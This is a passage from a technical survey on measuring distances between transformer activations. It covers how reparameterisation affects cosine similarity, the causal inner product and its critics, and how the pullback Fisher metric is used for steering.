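Dividing the first column of the unembedding matrix by 10 undoes the change. A token whose row was $(3,2)$ now has the row $(0.3,2)$. Its logit for the first activation was $3\cdot1+2\cdot1=5$ and is still $0.3\cdot10+2\cdot1=5$. Every token's logit stays the same on every text, so no test of the model's outputs could distinguish the two versions.

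Multiplying the gain by $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ instead gives a cosine of −0.98. The same pair of activations can therefore look unrelated, almost identical or almost opposite by cosine similarity. Euclidean distance also depends on the version, as it is 2 in the first two and 20 in the third.

The pullback metric doesn't have this problem. If a matrix $A$ turns each activation $x$ into $Ax$ and the later weights undo it, a step $\delta$ becomes $A\delta$ and the Jacobian $J$ becomes $JA^{-1}$. The resulting step in the output is still $JA^{-1}A\delta=J\delta$. We also need a well-defined distance between outputs, and the Euclidean distance between logits isn't quite well defined. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding shifts all of a text's logits by the same amount, which doesn't change its probabilities. But the amount differs between texts, so the distances between their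 logits can change. The Fisher metric avoids this because it measures the output by its probabilities.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same freedom in linear models that recommend items to users. The data are a table $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model learns two matrices $A$ and $B$ so that $XAB^\top$ is close to $X$. Each row of $B$ is the vector for one item, and practitioners often use the cosine between two rows to judge how similar the items are. One common training objective is

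$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|^2,$$

where the second term discourages large weights. $A$ and $B$ appear only as the product $AB^\top$. We can therefore multiply the columns of $A$ by any nonzero numbers and divide the columns of $B$ by the same numbers, and the fit, the penalty and all the predictions stay the same. The cosines between items do not. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of these numbers makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0, so that every item is similar only to itself.

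Another common objective penalises the two sides separately:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\left(\|XA\|^2+\|B\|^2\right).$$

This removes the freedom to rescale, because rescaling now changes the penalty. If two numbers must multiply to 1, the sum of their squares is 2 when both are 1, but 100.01 when they are 10 and 0.1. The solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

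They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters. With the first objective, three reasonable rescalings gave very different results for which items were alike. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but tested only linear models.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) extends the argument to neural networks in general and concludes that their activations are defined only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix. Cain trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden activations by such a matrix and undid the change in the last layer. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.72. This means that roughly one or two neighbours in ten changed,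 fewer than the 28% or so that Cain infers, because Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. Two lists that share eight out of ten neighbours, for example, have an overlap of only 0.67.

In these experiments, a linear layer read the activations directly, but each part of a transformer normalises the residual stream before reading it.

### What normalisation rules out

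Suppose we multiply every activation in the residual stream by a matrix $A$ and try to undo this after the next RMSNorm. The normalisation now divides by the length of $Ah$ instead of the length of $h$, so we get

$$A^{-1}\,\mathrm{norm}(Ah)=\frac{\|h\|}{\|Ah\|}\,\mathrm{norm}(h).$$

With $A=\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$, the factor in front is 0.1 for $h=(1,0)$ and 1 for $h=(0,1)$. No fixed matrix can correct for a factor that varies between activations. The factor is constant only if $A$ scales all lengths equally. Such an $A$ is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform rescaling, and it leaves cosines unchanged.

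Bouhsine uses a similar fact to answer Steck and colleagues. If training forces the item vectors to have length one, rescaling the columns will usually break this constraint, so the freedom to rescale disappears. Bouhsine claims to prove that every rescaling breaks the constraint, but there are exceptions. The vectors $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$ still have length one after we multiply the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$, yet their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. When there are many item vectors in varied directions, no rescaling can keep all their lengths at one, so the conclusion holds in practice.

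Rotating the stream does work, and *SliceGPT* (2024), which describes a method for shrinking language models, has a theorem to this effect. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists the exact changes to the weights. First we multiply each gain into the weight matrices that follow it, because a gain stretches particular coordinates and so would interfere with a rotation. Then we apply a rotation $Q$ to the table of token vectors and to every matrix that writes to the stream. Since a sum of rotated vectors is the rotated sum, every activation $h$ becomes $Qh$. Normalising gives $Q\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$, as rotation doesn't change length. Finally we replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WQ^\top$, and

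$$WQ^\top Q\,\mathrm{norm}(h)=W\,\mathrm{norm}(h).$$

Every part of the network therefore computes what it did before. *ARO* (2026) points out that the rotation must be the same in all layers. Otherwise the residual connection would add vectors written in different coordinates, and the network would need an extra matrix on that path to convert them.

We can also multiply the token vectors and all the writing matrices by 10. Every activation becomes ten times as long, and normalisation removes the factor (apart from the effect of the tiny constant $\varepsilon$). A Euclidean distance of 5 in the residual stream therefore has no meaning by itself, since it would be 50 in the rescaled model. But the ratio of two Euclidean distances stays the same, and so do the nearest neighbours. Cosines between activations are also the same in all these versions of the model, so the reparameterisation argument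 fails against cosine similarity in a residual stream with RMSNorm, provided we read the activations before the gain.

This guarantee covers only changes of coordinates that work for any weights. Two networks could also compute the same function by entirely different internal steps, and then their cosines may differ.

After the gain, the first example still applies, and cosines are arbitrary. This is awkward, because the vector after the gain is what the next part of the network receives. One solution is to measure distance one step later, after the weight matrix that reads this vector. For the final normalisation this means comparing logits. (Some models, such as Gemma, use one matrix both as the table of token vectors and as the unembedding. Rescaling the gain there requires a separate copy for the unembedding.)

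Some transformers normalise what each component writes to the residual stream as well as what it reads. *A Categorical Atlas* shows that in these models even rotating the stream changes the function the model computes, because no later matrix can absorb the gain applied to the written update. This gives no new reason to doubt cosine similarity, which rotations leave unchanged.

Models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, allow one more free change. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of an activation's entries, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't affect anything that reads the stream. For example, $(1,-1,0)$ and $(1,1,-2)$ have a cosine of 0, but adding 5 to every entry gives $(6,4,5)$ and $(6,6,3)$, whose cosine is 0.95. The raw cosine is therefore not well defined in these models. It becomes well defined if we first subtract from each activation the mean of its own entries. Subtracting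 a dataset's average activation isn't enough, because the added number can differ from one activation to the next.

### Queries and keys

Each attention part has several heads. A head multiplies the normalised activation at each token position by two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to get two short vectors, the query and the key. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key determines how much information the head brings over from the earlier token. If we multiply all the keys by an invertible matrix and all the queries by the inverse of its transpose, every dot product stays the same. Unless the model normalises queries and keys, any invertible matrix works, so cosines between keys are as arbitrary as in the first example.

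Many models use RoPE, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position before comparing them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the matrix must be compatible with all these rotations, which leaves one free scale factor and one free angle for each pair. A head with 128 coordinates still has 64 free scale factors, which is enough to change the cosines.

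This can affect a model's output. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory on long texts, uses the cosine similarity between keys to decide which ones to discard. Yao and colleagues point out that two versions of the same model could therefore discard different tokens. They propose a distance that avoids this. For two keys $k$ and $k'$, it equals

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{average}_q\,\big(q^\top k-q^\top k'\big)^2},$$

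where the average runs over the queries $q$ that occur. It measures how much the dot product typically changes when one key replaces the other. Like the pullback metric, it measures a difference by its effect on what comes next, and reparameterisation leaves it alone for the same reason.

### Which quantities survive which changes

The three cases fit into a general scheme from Yao and colleagues. They argue that the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, is a family of claims that differ in which changes of coordinates they treat as irrelevant. A researcher should therefore state where in the network the activations come from, what kind of object the method produces and which changes would leave the conclusion intact. The architecture requires at least that a claim about the function the model computes hold under every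 change of coordinates that adjusting the weights can compensate for. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements accordingly.

| Change of coordinates | Quantities that survive it |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, with or without a shift | Exact rank of a set of centred activations; which subspaces contain which |
| Rotation and common rescaling, with or without a shift | Also cosines between directions, nearest neighbours, effective rank |
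| Rotation, with or without a shift | Also Euclidean distances, the size of a steering vector |

A direction here is usually the difference between two activations or two averages, so adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change it. That shift can, however, change the cosine between two raw activations. This isn't a problem in a stream with RMSNorm, because shifting the stream would change the model's computation.

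Multiplying every vector in the residual stream by the same constant changes a steering vector's length but not the ratio of that length to the average activation length. Sofroniew and colleagues are therefore right to state steering strength as a fraction of that average.

Nobody uses all these versions of a model. Training produces one set of weights, and the distances between the model's activations are facts about those weights. Yao and colleagues accept this objection, but argue that such a distance describes one training run, and that researchers who want to generalise from it have to show that it stays stable when they retrain the model from a different random start.

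The objection has some merit, because training doesn't arrive at one of the equivalent sets of weights at random. A penalty on large weights, for example, gives some versions a higher training loss than others, as in the second objective of Steck and colleagues. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that gradient descent, the standard training method, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular in the ordinary Euclidean sense, even though the training objective doesn't require it. Someone who monitors or steers a particular model also needs to consider only its trained weights. A cosine that depends on those weights may still predict the model's behaviour well, and they can test whether it does.

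### Probe directions and displacement vectors

A displacement is something we add to an activation, such as a steering vector. A probe is a list of weights whose dot product with an activation measures how strongly a concept is present. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers often compare them by cosine or use a probe's weights as a steering vector. But a change of coordinates changes them differently. If an invertible matrix $A$ maps each activation $x$ to $Ax$, a displacement $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ (the inverse transpose of $A$ times $w$) to give the same readings.

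For example, suppose the probe and the displacement are both $(1,1)$, so their cosine is 1. Changing coordinates by $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ turns the displacement into $(10,1)$ and the probe into $(0.1,1)$. Their dot product is still 2, so the displacement raises the probe's reading by as much as before, but their cosine drops to 0.20.

In a model with RMSNorm, rotations and a common rescaling are the only coordinate changes to the residual stream that the weights can compensate for. A probe and a displacement rotate together, and rescaling doesn't change their directions, so the cosine between them is well defined. But rescaling changes their lengths in opposite ways, so if we use a probe's weights as a steering vector, we have to set the strength separately. If the stream becomes ten times as long, the probe's weights become ten times smaller, and adding them to the stream has a hundredth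 of the relative effect.

Even where the cosine is well defined, a probe can point in a different direction from the displacement it detects. If a concept adds $(1,10)$ to an activation, the probe $(1,0)$ measures the concept's strength exactly, though it is 84 degrees away from the displacement. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two directions can be almost perpendicular in general, but must be closely aligned if both vectors have lengths near 1.

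### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) try to use meaning to determine the geometry. They replace the dot product $u^\top v$ with an inner product $u^\top Mv$, where $M$ is a matrix they must choose. This matrix determines which vectors count as perpendicular and how long each one is.

They study the final activation and the unembedding vectors $\gamma$, the rows of the unembedding matrix. A concept has two values, such as male and female, and can be changed without changing anything else. Pairs of words like "king" and "queen" show its direction in the unembedding, $\gamma_W$. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary whatever the value of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.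 English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

A causal inner product makes the directions of any two separable concepts perpendicular, $\gamma_W^\top M\gamma_Z=0$. This is useful for steering. A good steering vector for gender should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without favouring French over English. It must therefore have a positive dot product with the gender direction, $\gamma_W$, and a dot product of zero with the directions of all concepts separable from gender. The vector $M\gamma_W$ meets both conditions. A causal inner product thus turns a direction for measuring a concept into one for changing it, a link between probes and displacements that the ordinary dot product doesn't provide.

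To estimate $M$, Park and colleagues assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, shouldn't tell us whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

$$M=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1},$$

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Using it amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products. The assumption doesn't settle $M$ completely. One free number remains for each dimension, or 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model that they studied. They set all of these numbers to 1 and say that they have no principle for choosing.

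In LLaMA-2, most of the 27 concepts tested were nearly perpendicular to each other under the causal inner product. Steering also worked as predicted. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king", and adding a small multiple of $M\gamma_W$ for gender changed it to "Queen". Most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, but the causal inner product did clearly better. For example, the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many separable concepts under the ordinary dot product, and much less under the causal one. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed, but the causal one still worked. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) adds some practical support. Its method breaks each unembedding vector into a few learned features, and these features made no sense unless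 the vectors were whitened first.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that whitening makes almost everything perpendicular, whether or not the model has learned anything. The cosines between random vectors in $n$ dimensions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes the cosines between token vectors towards similarly small values by removing the directions the vectors share. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, whitening would make all its token vectors practically perpendicular, and any invented category would look like a real one. For example, if someone grouped the letters a, b and c, the group's direction $a+b+c$ would be perpendicular to the difference $a-b$ between two of its members.

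Golechha and colleagues tested this by rerunning the code from a follow-up study, in which Park and others had found perpendicular directions in hierarchies such as animals and mammals. They found the same pattern for categories of random objects, and for real categories when they replaced the unembedding with an untrained random matrix. Joy and sadness also came out perpendicular, although Golechha and colleagues expected opposites to point in opposite directions. This result is weaker evidence, because joy and sadness are both emotions and what they share could offset the contrast. The random controls don't depend on how opposites should behave, and they show that perpendicular directions are poor evidence that the inner product captures meaning.

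Pairs of concepts that are not perpendicular might be better evidence. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept that whitening can produce near-perpendicular directions by itself, so they look at the exceptions. Among 28 contrasts between languages in three models, the remaining overlaps matched known relationships between the languages. But we have to set aside overlaps between contrasts that share a term. If $e$, $f$ and $g$ are perpendicular vectors of equal length, the differences $f-e$ and $g-e$ have a cosine of 0.5 simply because both contain $e$. This affects contrasts that share a language, and some verb concepts in LLaMA-2, such as "accept" to "accepts" and "accept" to "accepted". Overlaps between contrasts with no shared language are more informative, but related languages also share many spellings, which could produce some of the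 overlap.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, report what looks like a stronger negative result. They took concept directions from activations in one language and tried to transfer them to another, across 17 models and four pairs of languages. Whitening by the unembedding covariance beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases. Whitening by a fake covariance matrix, with the same amounts of variation but in random directions, beat plain alignment in 51.0%.

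However, this is not a clean test of the causal inner product, because it treats displacements as probes. Acharya and colleagues multiply activations by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$, which in Park and colleagues' theory is the right factor for unembedding vectors. Activations need the inverse, $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{1/2}$. Acharya and colleagues also find that concept directions in activations lie mostly where the unembedding varies little, while differences between unembedding vectors lie mostly where it varies a lot. This fits the theory. The formula $M\gamma_W$ predicts a shift of this kind, because the inverse covariance shrinks directions with high variation relative to those with low variation. For example, if the variances are 100 and 1, it turns $(10,1)$ into $(0.1,1)$.

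Park and colleagues do not establish how their inner product would apply to intermediate layers. Their derivation also assumes that any invertible matrix may transform the final activations, which does not hold for the residual stream before normalisation.

### Well defined and meaningful

The causal inner product gives the same values under all the changes of coordinates that Park and colleagues consider. If $A$ transforms the unembedding vectors, it transforms their covariance too, and the two effects cancel. But the same is true when the unembedding is a random matrix and the concepts are nonsense. A distance that is 0 between identical activations and 1 between any others is also unchanged by every reparameterisation, yet it doesn't measure which concepts are alike.

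More than one cosine is well defined, so being well defined doesn't determine which to use. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, rotating all the activations or rescaling them by the same factor changes neither the cosine between raw activations nor the cosine after subtracting the dataset's average activation. But the two cosines can disagree completely, because two vectors that point in almost the same direction can point in opposite directions once the average is subtracted.

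A distance that depends on arbitrary features of the weights can still be useful in the model where we measure it. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice, but they argue that the cosines between keys can't explain why. We therefore have to test whether a distance tracks meaning, and the answer may differ between models, layers and kinds of meaning. For behaviour, the pullback metric is a natural standard of comparison. If it were nearly the same in all directions, ordinary distances would be good enough, at least for small steps.

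## How uneven is the model's own metric on its activations?

The metric is very uneven in the models that researchers have measured. Around a typical activation, steps in a small share of directions account for most of the possible change in the next-token distribution, and steps in the other directions barely change it. This unevenness alone doesn't show that Euclidean distance misranks real pairs of activations, because the ranking also depends on which directions those activations differ in.

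Most of these measurements use the pullback Fisher metric, which uses KL divergence to measure how much the output changes. We can build it for the final activation and then pull it back to earlier layers.

### The metric at the final layer

Write $z$ for the activation after the final normalisation and $w_v$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $v$. A step $\Delta$ from $z$ changes that token's logit by $s_v=w_v^\top\Delta$. The softmax multiplies each old probability $p_v$ by $e^{s_v}$ and divides by the new total, so the divergence from the old distribution $p$ to the new one $p'$ is

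$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\log\sum_v p_v e^{s_v}-\sum_v p_v s_v.$$

For small changes, the first term is approximately the mean of the $s_v$ plus half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability. The second term subtracts the mean, which leaves half the variance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,\qquad H=\sum_v p_v\,(w_v-\bar w)(w_v-\bar w)^\top,\qquad \bar w=\sum_v p_v w_v.$$

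$H$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows under the current prediction, also called the Fisher information of the softmax. A step changes the prediction only if it changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts.

Suppose only two tokens are possible and a step raises the logit of one by 0.1. If each has a probability of 50%, the variance of the logit change is $0.5\cdot0.5\cdot0.1^2=0.0025$ and the KL divergence is about half that, 0.00125. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the same step gives a divergence of about 0.00005, which is 25 times smaller.

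### Why confident predictions depend on few directions

If the model puts all its probability on $k$ tokens, $H$ is the covariance of $k$ points, which can vary in at most $k-1$ directions. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a context in which only "father" and "uncle" are likely. $H$ then has one positive eigenvalue, along the difference between those two tokens' rows. The direction from "father" to "mother" is missing, because a small step along it can't make "mother" likely when its probability is practically zero.

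A real softmax gives every token some probability, so the other eigenvalues are tiny rather than zero. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) notes that the rank of $H$ can in principle be as high as the smaller of the model's width and the vocabulary size minus one. But most of the weight of $H$ lies in the few directions that separate the likely tokens. $H$ also shrinks as a whole when the model is more confident, as in the example with 99% and 1%.

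On ordinary text, the metric is concentrated but has a long tail of smaller eigenvalues. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) found that the eigenvalues of $H$ fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so that the twentieth largest is about half the tenth. This held from the second eigenvalue to the eightieth, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models' predictions were also spread widely, with the 512 most probable tokens together having only 90% of the probability on average.

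### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

A small step $\delta$ from an activation $h$ at an earlier layer becomes approximately $J\delta$ at the end of the network, where $J$ is the Jacobian of everything in between. Substituting this for $\Delta$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,\qquad G=J^\top H J.$$

This is the general pullback formula, with Fisher information measuring length in the output. Unlike a Euclidean metric carried back from the final activation, $G$ can be intrinsically curved, because the Fisher metric makes the set of all probability distributions part of a sphere. The square roots of the probabilities are the coordinates on that sphere, since their squares sum to one.

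*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that $G$ is exactly the second derivative of the KL divergence at $\delta=0$, even though the formula treats the later layers as linear around $h$. The layers' curvature contributes nothing there because its term in the full second derivative is multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero where the two distributions coincide.

Errors therefore come only from the size of the step. For a change $s$ in the logits of any size, *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives the exact expression

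$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\int_0^1(1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{p(t)}(s)\,dt,$$

where $p(t)$ is the prediction after a fraction $t$ of the change. The quadratic formula replaces $p(t)$ with the starting prediction, and at earlier layers it also ignores the bending of the layers.

For small steps, both errors are minor. Picozzi compared the formula with the measured KL divergence for 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt across 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

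Even a one-word change can be too large a step to treat the metric as constant. Cavanagh and colleagues apply the metric to the token vectors of a whole message. They took pairs of messages that differ in one or two tokens and used the metric to measure the same small step at several points on the line between them. The step's typical length was about four times greater near the middle of the line than at its ends in GPT-2-small, and about 1.6 times greater in Qwen3-0.6B. The points in the middle don't correspond to any real text, which may be why the models are so sensitive to changes there.

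### Using the matrix without building it

Each Llama-3-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, so $G$ has about 17 million entries, and computing it takes thousands of Jacobian computations per activation. Measuring a single step $\delta$ takes far less computation because it requires only the product $J\delta$, not all of $J$. The unembedding matrix turns this product into logit changes, whose probability-weighted variance is $\delta^\top G\delta$. Cavanagh and colleagues made about 1.5 million such measurements on Qwen3-0.6B in about five hours on one graphics processor.

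Finding the main directions of $G$, or solving equations that contain it, requires the product of $G$ with various vectors $v$. We can compute it from right to left as

$$Gv=J^\top\big(H(Jv)\big).$$

The first product is a Jacobian–vector product, as before. The second needs only the unembedding rows and the current probabilities. The third is a backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training.

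FishBack (Wang et al.) used these products to make a low-rank sketch of $G$ for models with 8 billion parameters. It first multiplied $G$ by 70 random vectors. The results lean towards the directions that $G$ stretches most. It then built a set of perpendicular unit vectors $Q$ that spans the results, computed the small matrix $Q^\top GQ$, and kept its 50 largest eigenvalues with their directions. This takes 140 products with $G$. To save more work, it restricted $H$ to the 1,000 most probable tokens and estimated each $Jv$ by running the later layers on two slightly different activations and comparing the outputs.

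Because of the sketch, the larger models took no longer to study than the small one. Experiments on GPT-2-small computed a full Jacobian at every step and took about three minutes of processor time per case. Those using the sketch took about one and a half minutes per case on Llama-3-8B and about two on Qwen3-8B.

Picozzi solves equations of the form $(G+\alpha I)x=q$ with conjugate gradients, a method that improves its estimate of $x$ with each product of $G$ and a vector. The term $\alpha I$ keeps the solution from becoming very large along directions where $G$ is nearly zero. If $\alpha$ is 1% of the largest eigenvalue of $G$, 85 iterations are enough to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation to one millionth of the size of $q$, regardless of the model's width.

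### How concentrated the metric is

Wang and colleagues report an effective rank for $G$ at ten layers in three models. They divide the eigenvalues by their sum, compute the entropy of the result and exponentiate it. If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this gives $k$. (Everett's effective rank uses the singular values of a Jacobian instead of the eigenvalues of $G$, so the numbers aren't comparable.)

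| Model | Layer | Median effective rank | Share of width | Deviation from the nearest scaled identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-2-small | 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 99.4% |
| GPT-2-small | 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2-small | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 4.25 | 0.10% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 5.63 | 0.14% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 4.45 | 0.11% | – |
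| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 3.15 | 0.08% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 4.54 | 0.11% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 6.07 | 0.15% | – |

In GPT-2-small, the eigenvalues of $G$ fall by a factor of more than a million within the first few hundred directions. The condition number of $G$ is between 49 million and 95 million. Since $G$ measures squared length, a step in the most sensitive direction is roughly 7,000 to 10,000 times as long under $G$ as a step of the same size in the least sensitive direction.

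The concentration in GPT-2-small is strongest in the early layers, where the distortions of all later layers can build up. The number of directions with a negligible effect grows towards the earlier layers, but the number with exactly zero effect need not, because the residual connection lets a change in the activations bypass each normalisation.

The figures for the 8-billion-parameter models, which look much more extreme, describe only the 50 directions that the sketch keeps. This method can't give an effective rank above 50, which is 1.2% of the width. If the eigenvalues fell in exact inverse proportion to their rank across all 4,096 directions, the true effective rank would be about 430, but the top 50 directions alone would give about 24. The measured values of 3 to 6 therefore show that the largest eigenvalues fall off steeply, but the weight of the tail is unknown.

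The choice of texts probably lowers these numbers as well. Wang and colleagues took their steering cases from positions where the three most likely next tokens were all verb forms from their test list and together had a probability of at least 70%. They searched between 44,000 and 166,000 text sequences for each type of verb change to find a few hundred such positions. Such confident predictions make $H$ concentrated, so the effective rank at an ordinary position may be higher.

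### What a deviation of 97% means

In GPT-2-small, $G$ differs by more than 97% from the nearest scaled identity matrix at every layer measured. This doesn't mean that Euclidean distance is 97% wrong, as deriving the number will show.

A scaled identity $cI$ is a metric that treats all directions alike. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of $G$. The squared difference between the two matrices, summed over all entries, is

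$$\|G-cI\|^2=\sum_i(\lambda_i-c)^2.$$

The best $c$ is the average eigenvalue. Inserting it and dividing by $\|G\|^2=\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ gives

$$\frac{\|G-cI\|}{\|G\|}=\sqrt{1-\frac rd},\qquad r=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The number $r$ is the participation rank. Like the effective rank, it equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, but for other spectra it gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues. A deviation of 97% means $r/d=1-0.97^2\approx0.06$. The deviations in the table correspond to participation ranks between about 6 and 33, out of 768 dimensions.

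The deviation is close to 100% for any metric whose weight is concentrated in a small fraction of its directions, even if the directions differ far less than they do in GPT-2-small. For example, suppose a metric has 768 eigenvalues, each inversely proportional to its rank. The metric stretches steps in the most sensitive direction only 28 times as much as steps in the least sensitive one, but the deviation is still 98%. This spectrum has a participation rank of 32 and an effective rank of 152, so the two measures can differ by a factor of almost five.

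A large deviation also does not determine how badly Euclidean distance performs. Suppose we take many steps of equal Euclidean length in random directions. Each step mixes hundreds of eigenvectors, so much of the unevenness averages out. The standard deviation of $\delta^\top G\delta$ is approximately $\sqrt{2/r}$ times its mean. A step's length under $G$ is the square root of $\delta^\top G\delta$, so it would typically vary by only about 13% at layer 11 of GPT-2-small, where $r$ is about 30, and by about 30% at layer 3, where $r$ is about 6. Euclidean length would therefore be a fairly good guide to how much random steps affect the output, despite deviations of 98% and more.

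Real differences between activations don't point in random directions, so we can't tell from the eigenvalues of $G$ how accurate Euclidean distance is for them. If they all lay along the same line, Euclidean distance would rank the effects of small steps correctly, however uneven $G$ was. If some pairs differed along a sensitive direction and others along an insensitive one, it could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

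### The geometry of the softmax

Steering is one way to test whether the unevenness matters in practice. A good steering vector changes one concept and disturbs the rest of the prediction as little as possible, so the best vector depends on how we measure disturbance. Park and colleagues worked out this dependence for the final activation.

Let $A(z)=\log\sum_v e^{w_v^\top z}$ be the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The KL divergence between the predictions at $z$ and $z'$ is exactly

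$$\mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,p_{z'})=A(z')-A(z)-\nabla A(z)^\top(z'-z).$$

This expression is a Bregman divergence. The function $A$ is convex, so its graph is shaped like a bowl, and the divergence is the height of the bowl at $z'$ above the plane that touches it at $z$. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $A$, so it gives the divergence for small steps.

The gradient $\nabla A(z)$ equals $\bar w$, the average unembedding row under the current prediction. Park and colleagues call $z$ the primal coordinates of the prediction and $\bar w$ its dual coordinates. Each determines the other if $H$ is invertible. A small step $\Delta$ in the primal coordinates becomes $H\Delta$ in the dual coordinates, so a path that is straight in one system is usually curved in the other.

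The primal and dual coordinates also give different midpoints between two predictions. Suppose one context gives "Paris" 79%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 20%, and another swaps the figures for the two cities. Halfway along the straight line between their final activations, which is the primal midpoint, the model predicts about 24% for each city and 53% for "the". Halfway in the dual coordinates, it predicts 40% for each city and 20% for "the", the average of the two predictions. The primal midpoint favours tokens that are reasonably likely in both contexts, while the dual midpoint also keeps tokens that are likely in only one.

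Dual steering adds a probe $\beta$ to the dual coordinates instead of adding it to the activation. Because of the relation between the coordinates, each small step $\Delta$ solves

$$H\Delta=\varepsilon\beta.$$

Dual steering turns a probe into a displacement using the covariance of the unembedding rows, with each token weighted by its current probability, so the direction of the displacement changes with the context. The causal inner product does something similar but weights every token in the vocabulary equally.

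Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with the same probe reading, dual steering reaches the one whose prediction diverges least from the original. Under stronger assumptions, it also changes everything except the concept as little as possible. Suppose the continuations of "He is my" are "father" (30%), "mother" (10%), "uncle" (15%), "aunt" (5%) and "friend" (40%). Ideal steering towards an even balance of male and female would make "father" and "mother" 20% each and "uncle" and "aunt" 10% each, leaving each pair's total and the probability of "friend" unchanged. No activation with the same probe reading comes closer to this ideal than the one dual steering reaches, provided that the probe alone determines the probability of the concept and the odds of female to male are the same in every pair.

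Neither condition holds exactly, but dual steering still kept the other probabilities steadier than ordinary steering in Gemma-3-4B. In one sentence ending with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary steering towards third-person verbs moved probability to the unrelated word "to" partway through. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". The advantage was smaller when the steering direction was the difference between two average activations. Ordinary steering then often kept the pair totals constant too, though it could still change the order of the other tokens.

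Confident predictions can leave the equation without a solution, because $\beta$ may lie outside the range of $H$. Park and colleagues replace $H$ with $H+\alpha I$, which first makes the model's prediction less certain, until the missing tokens have enough probability.

### Replacing the metric with the identity

FishBack extends this method to earlier layers, where researchers usually steer. It carries the probe back as $q=J^\top\beta$ and looks for the step that changes the probe's reading by a chosen amount $\rho$ at the lowest cost $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$. If $G$ is invertible, the solution is

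$$\delta=\frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1}q}\,G^{-1}q.$$

With the identity in place of $G$, this becomes a step along $q$ itself.

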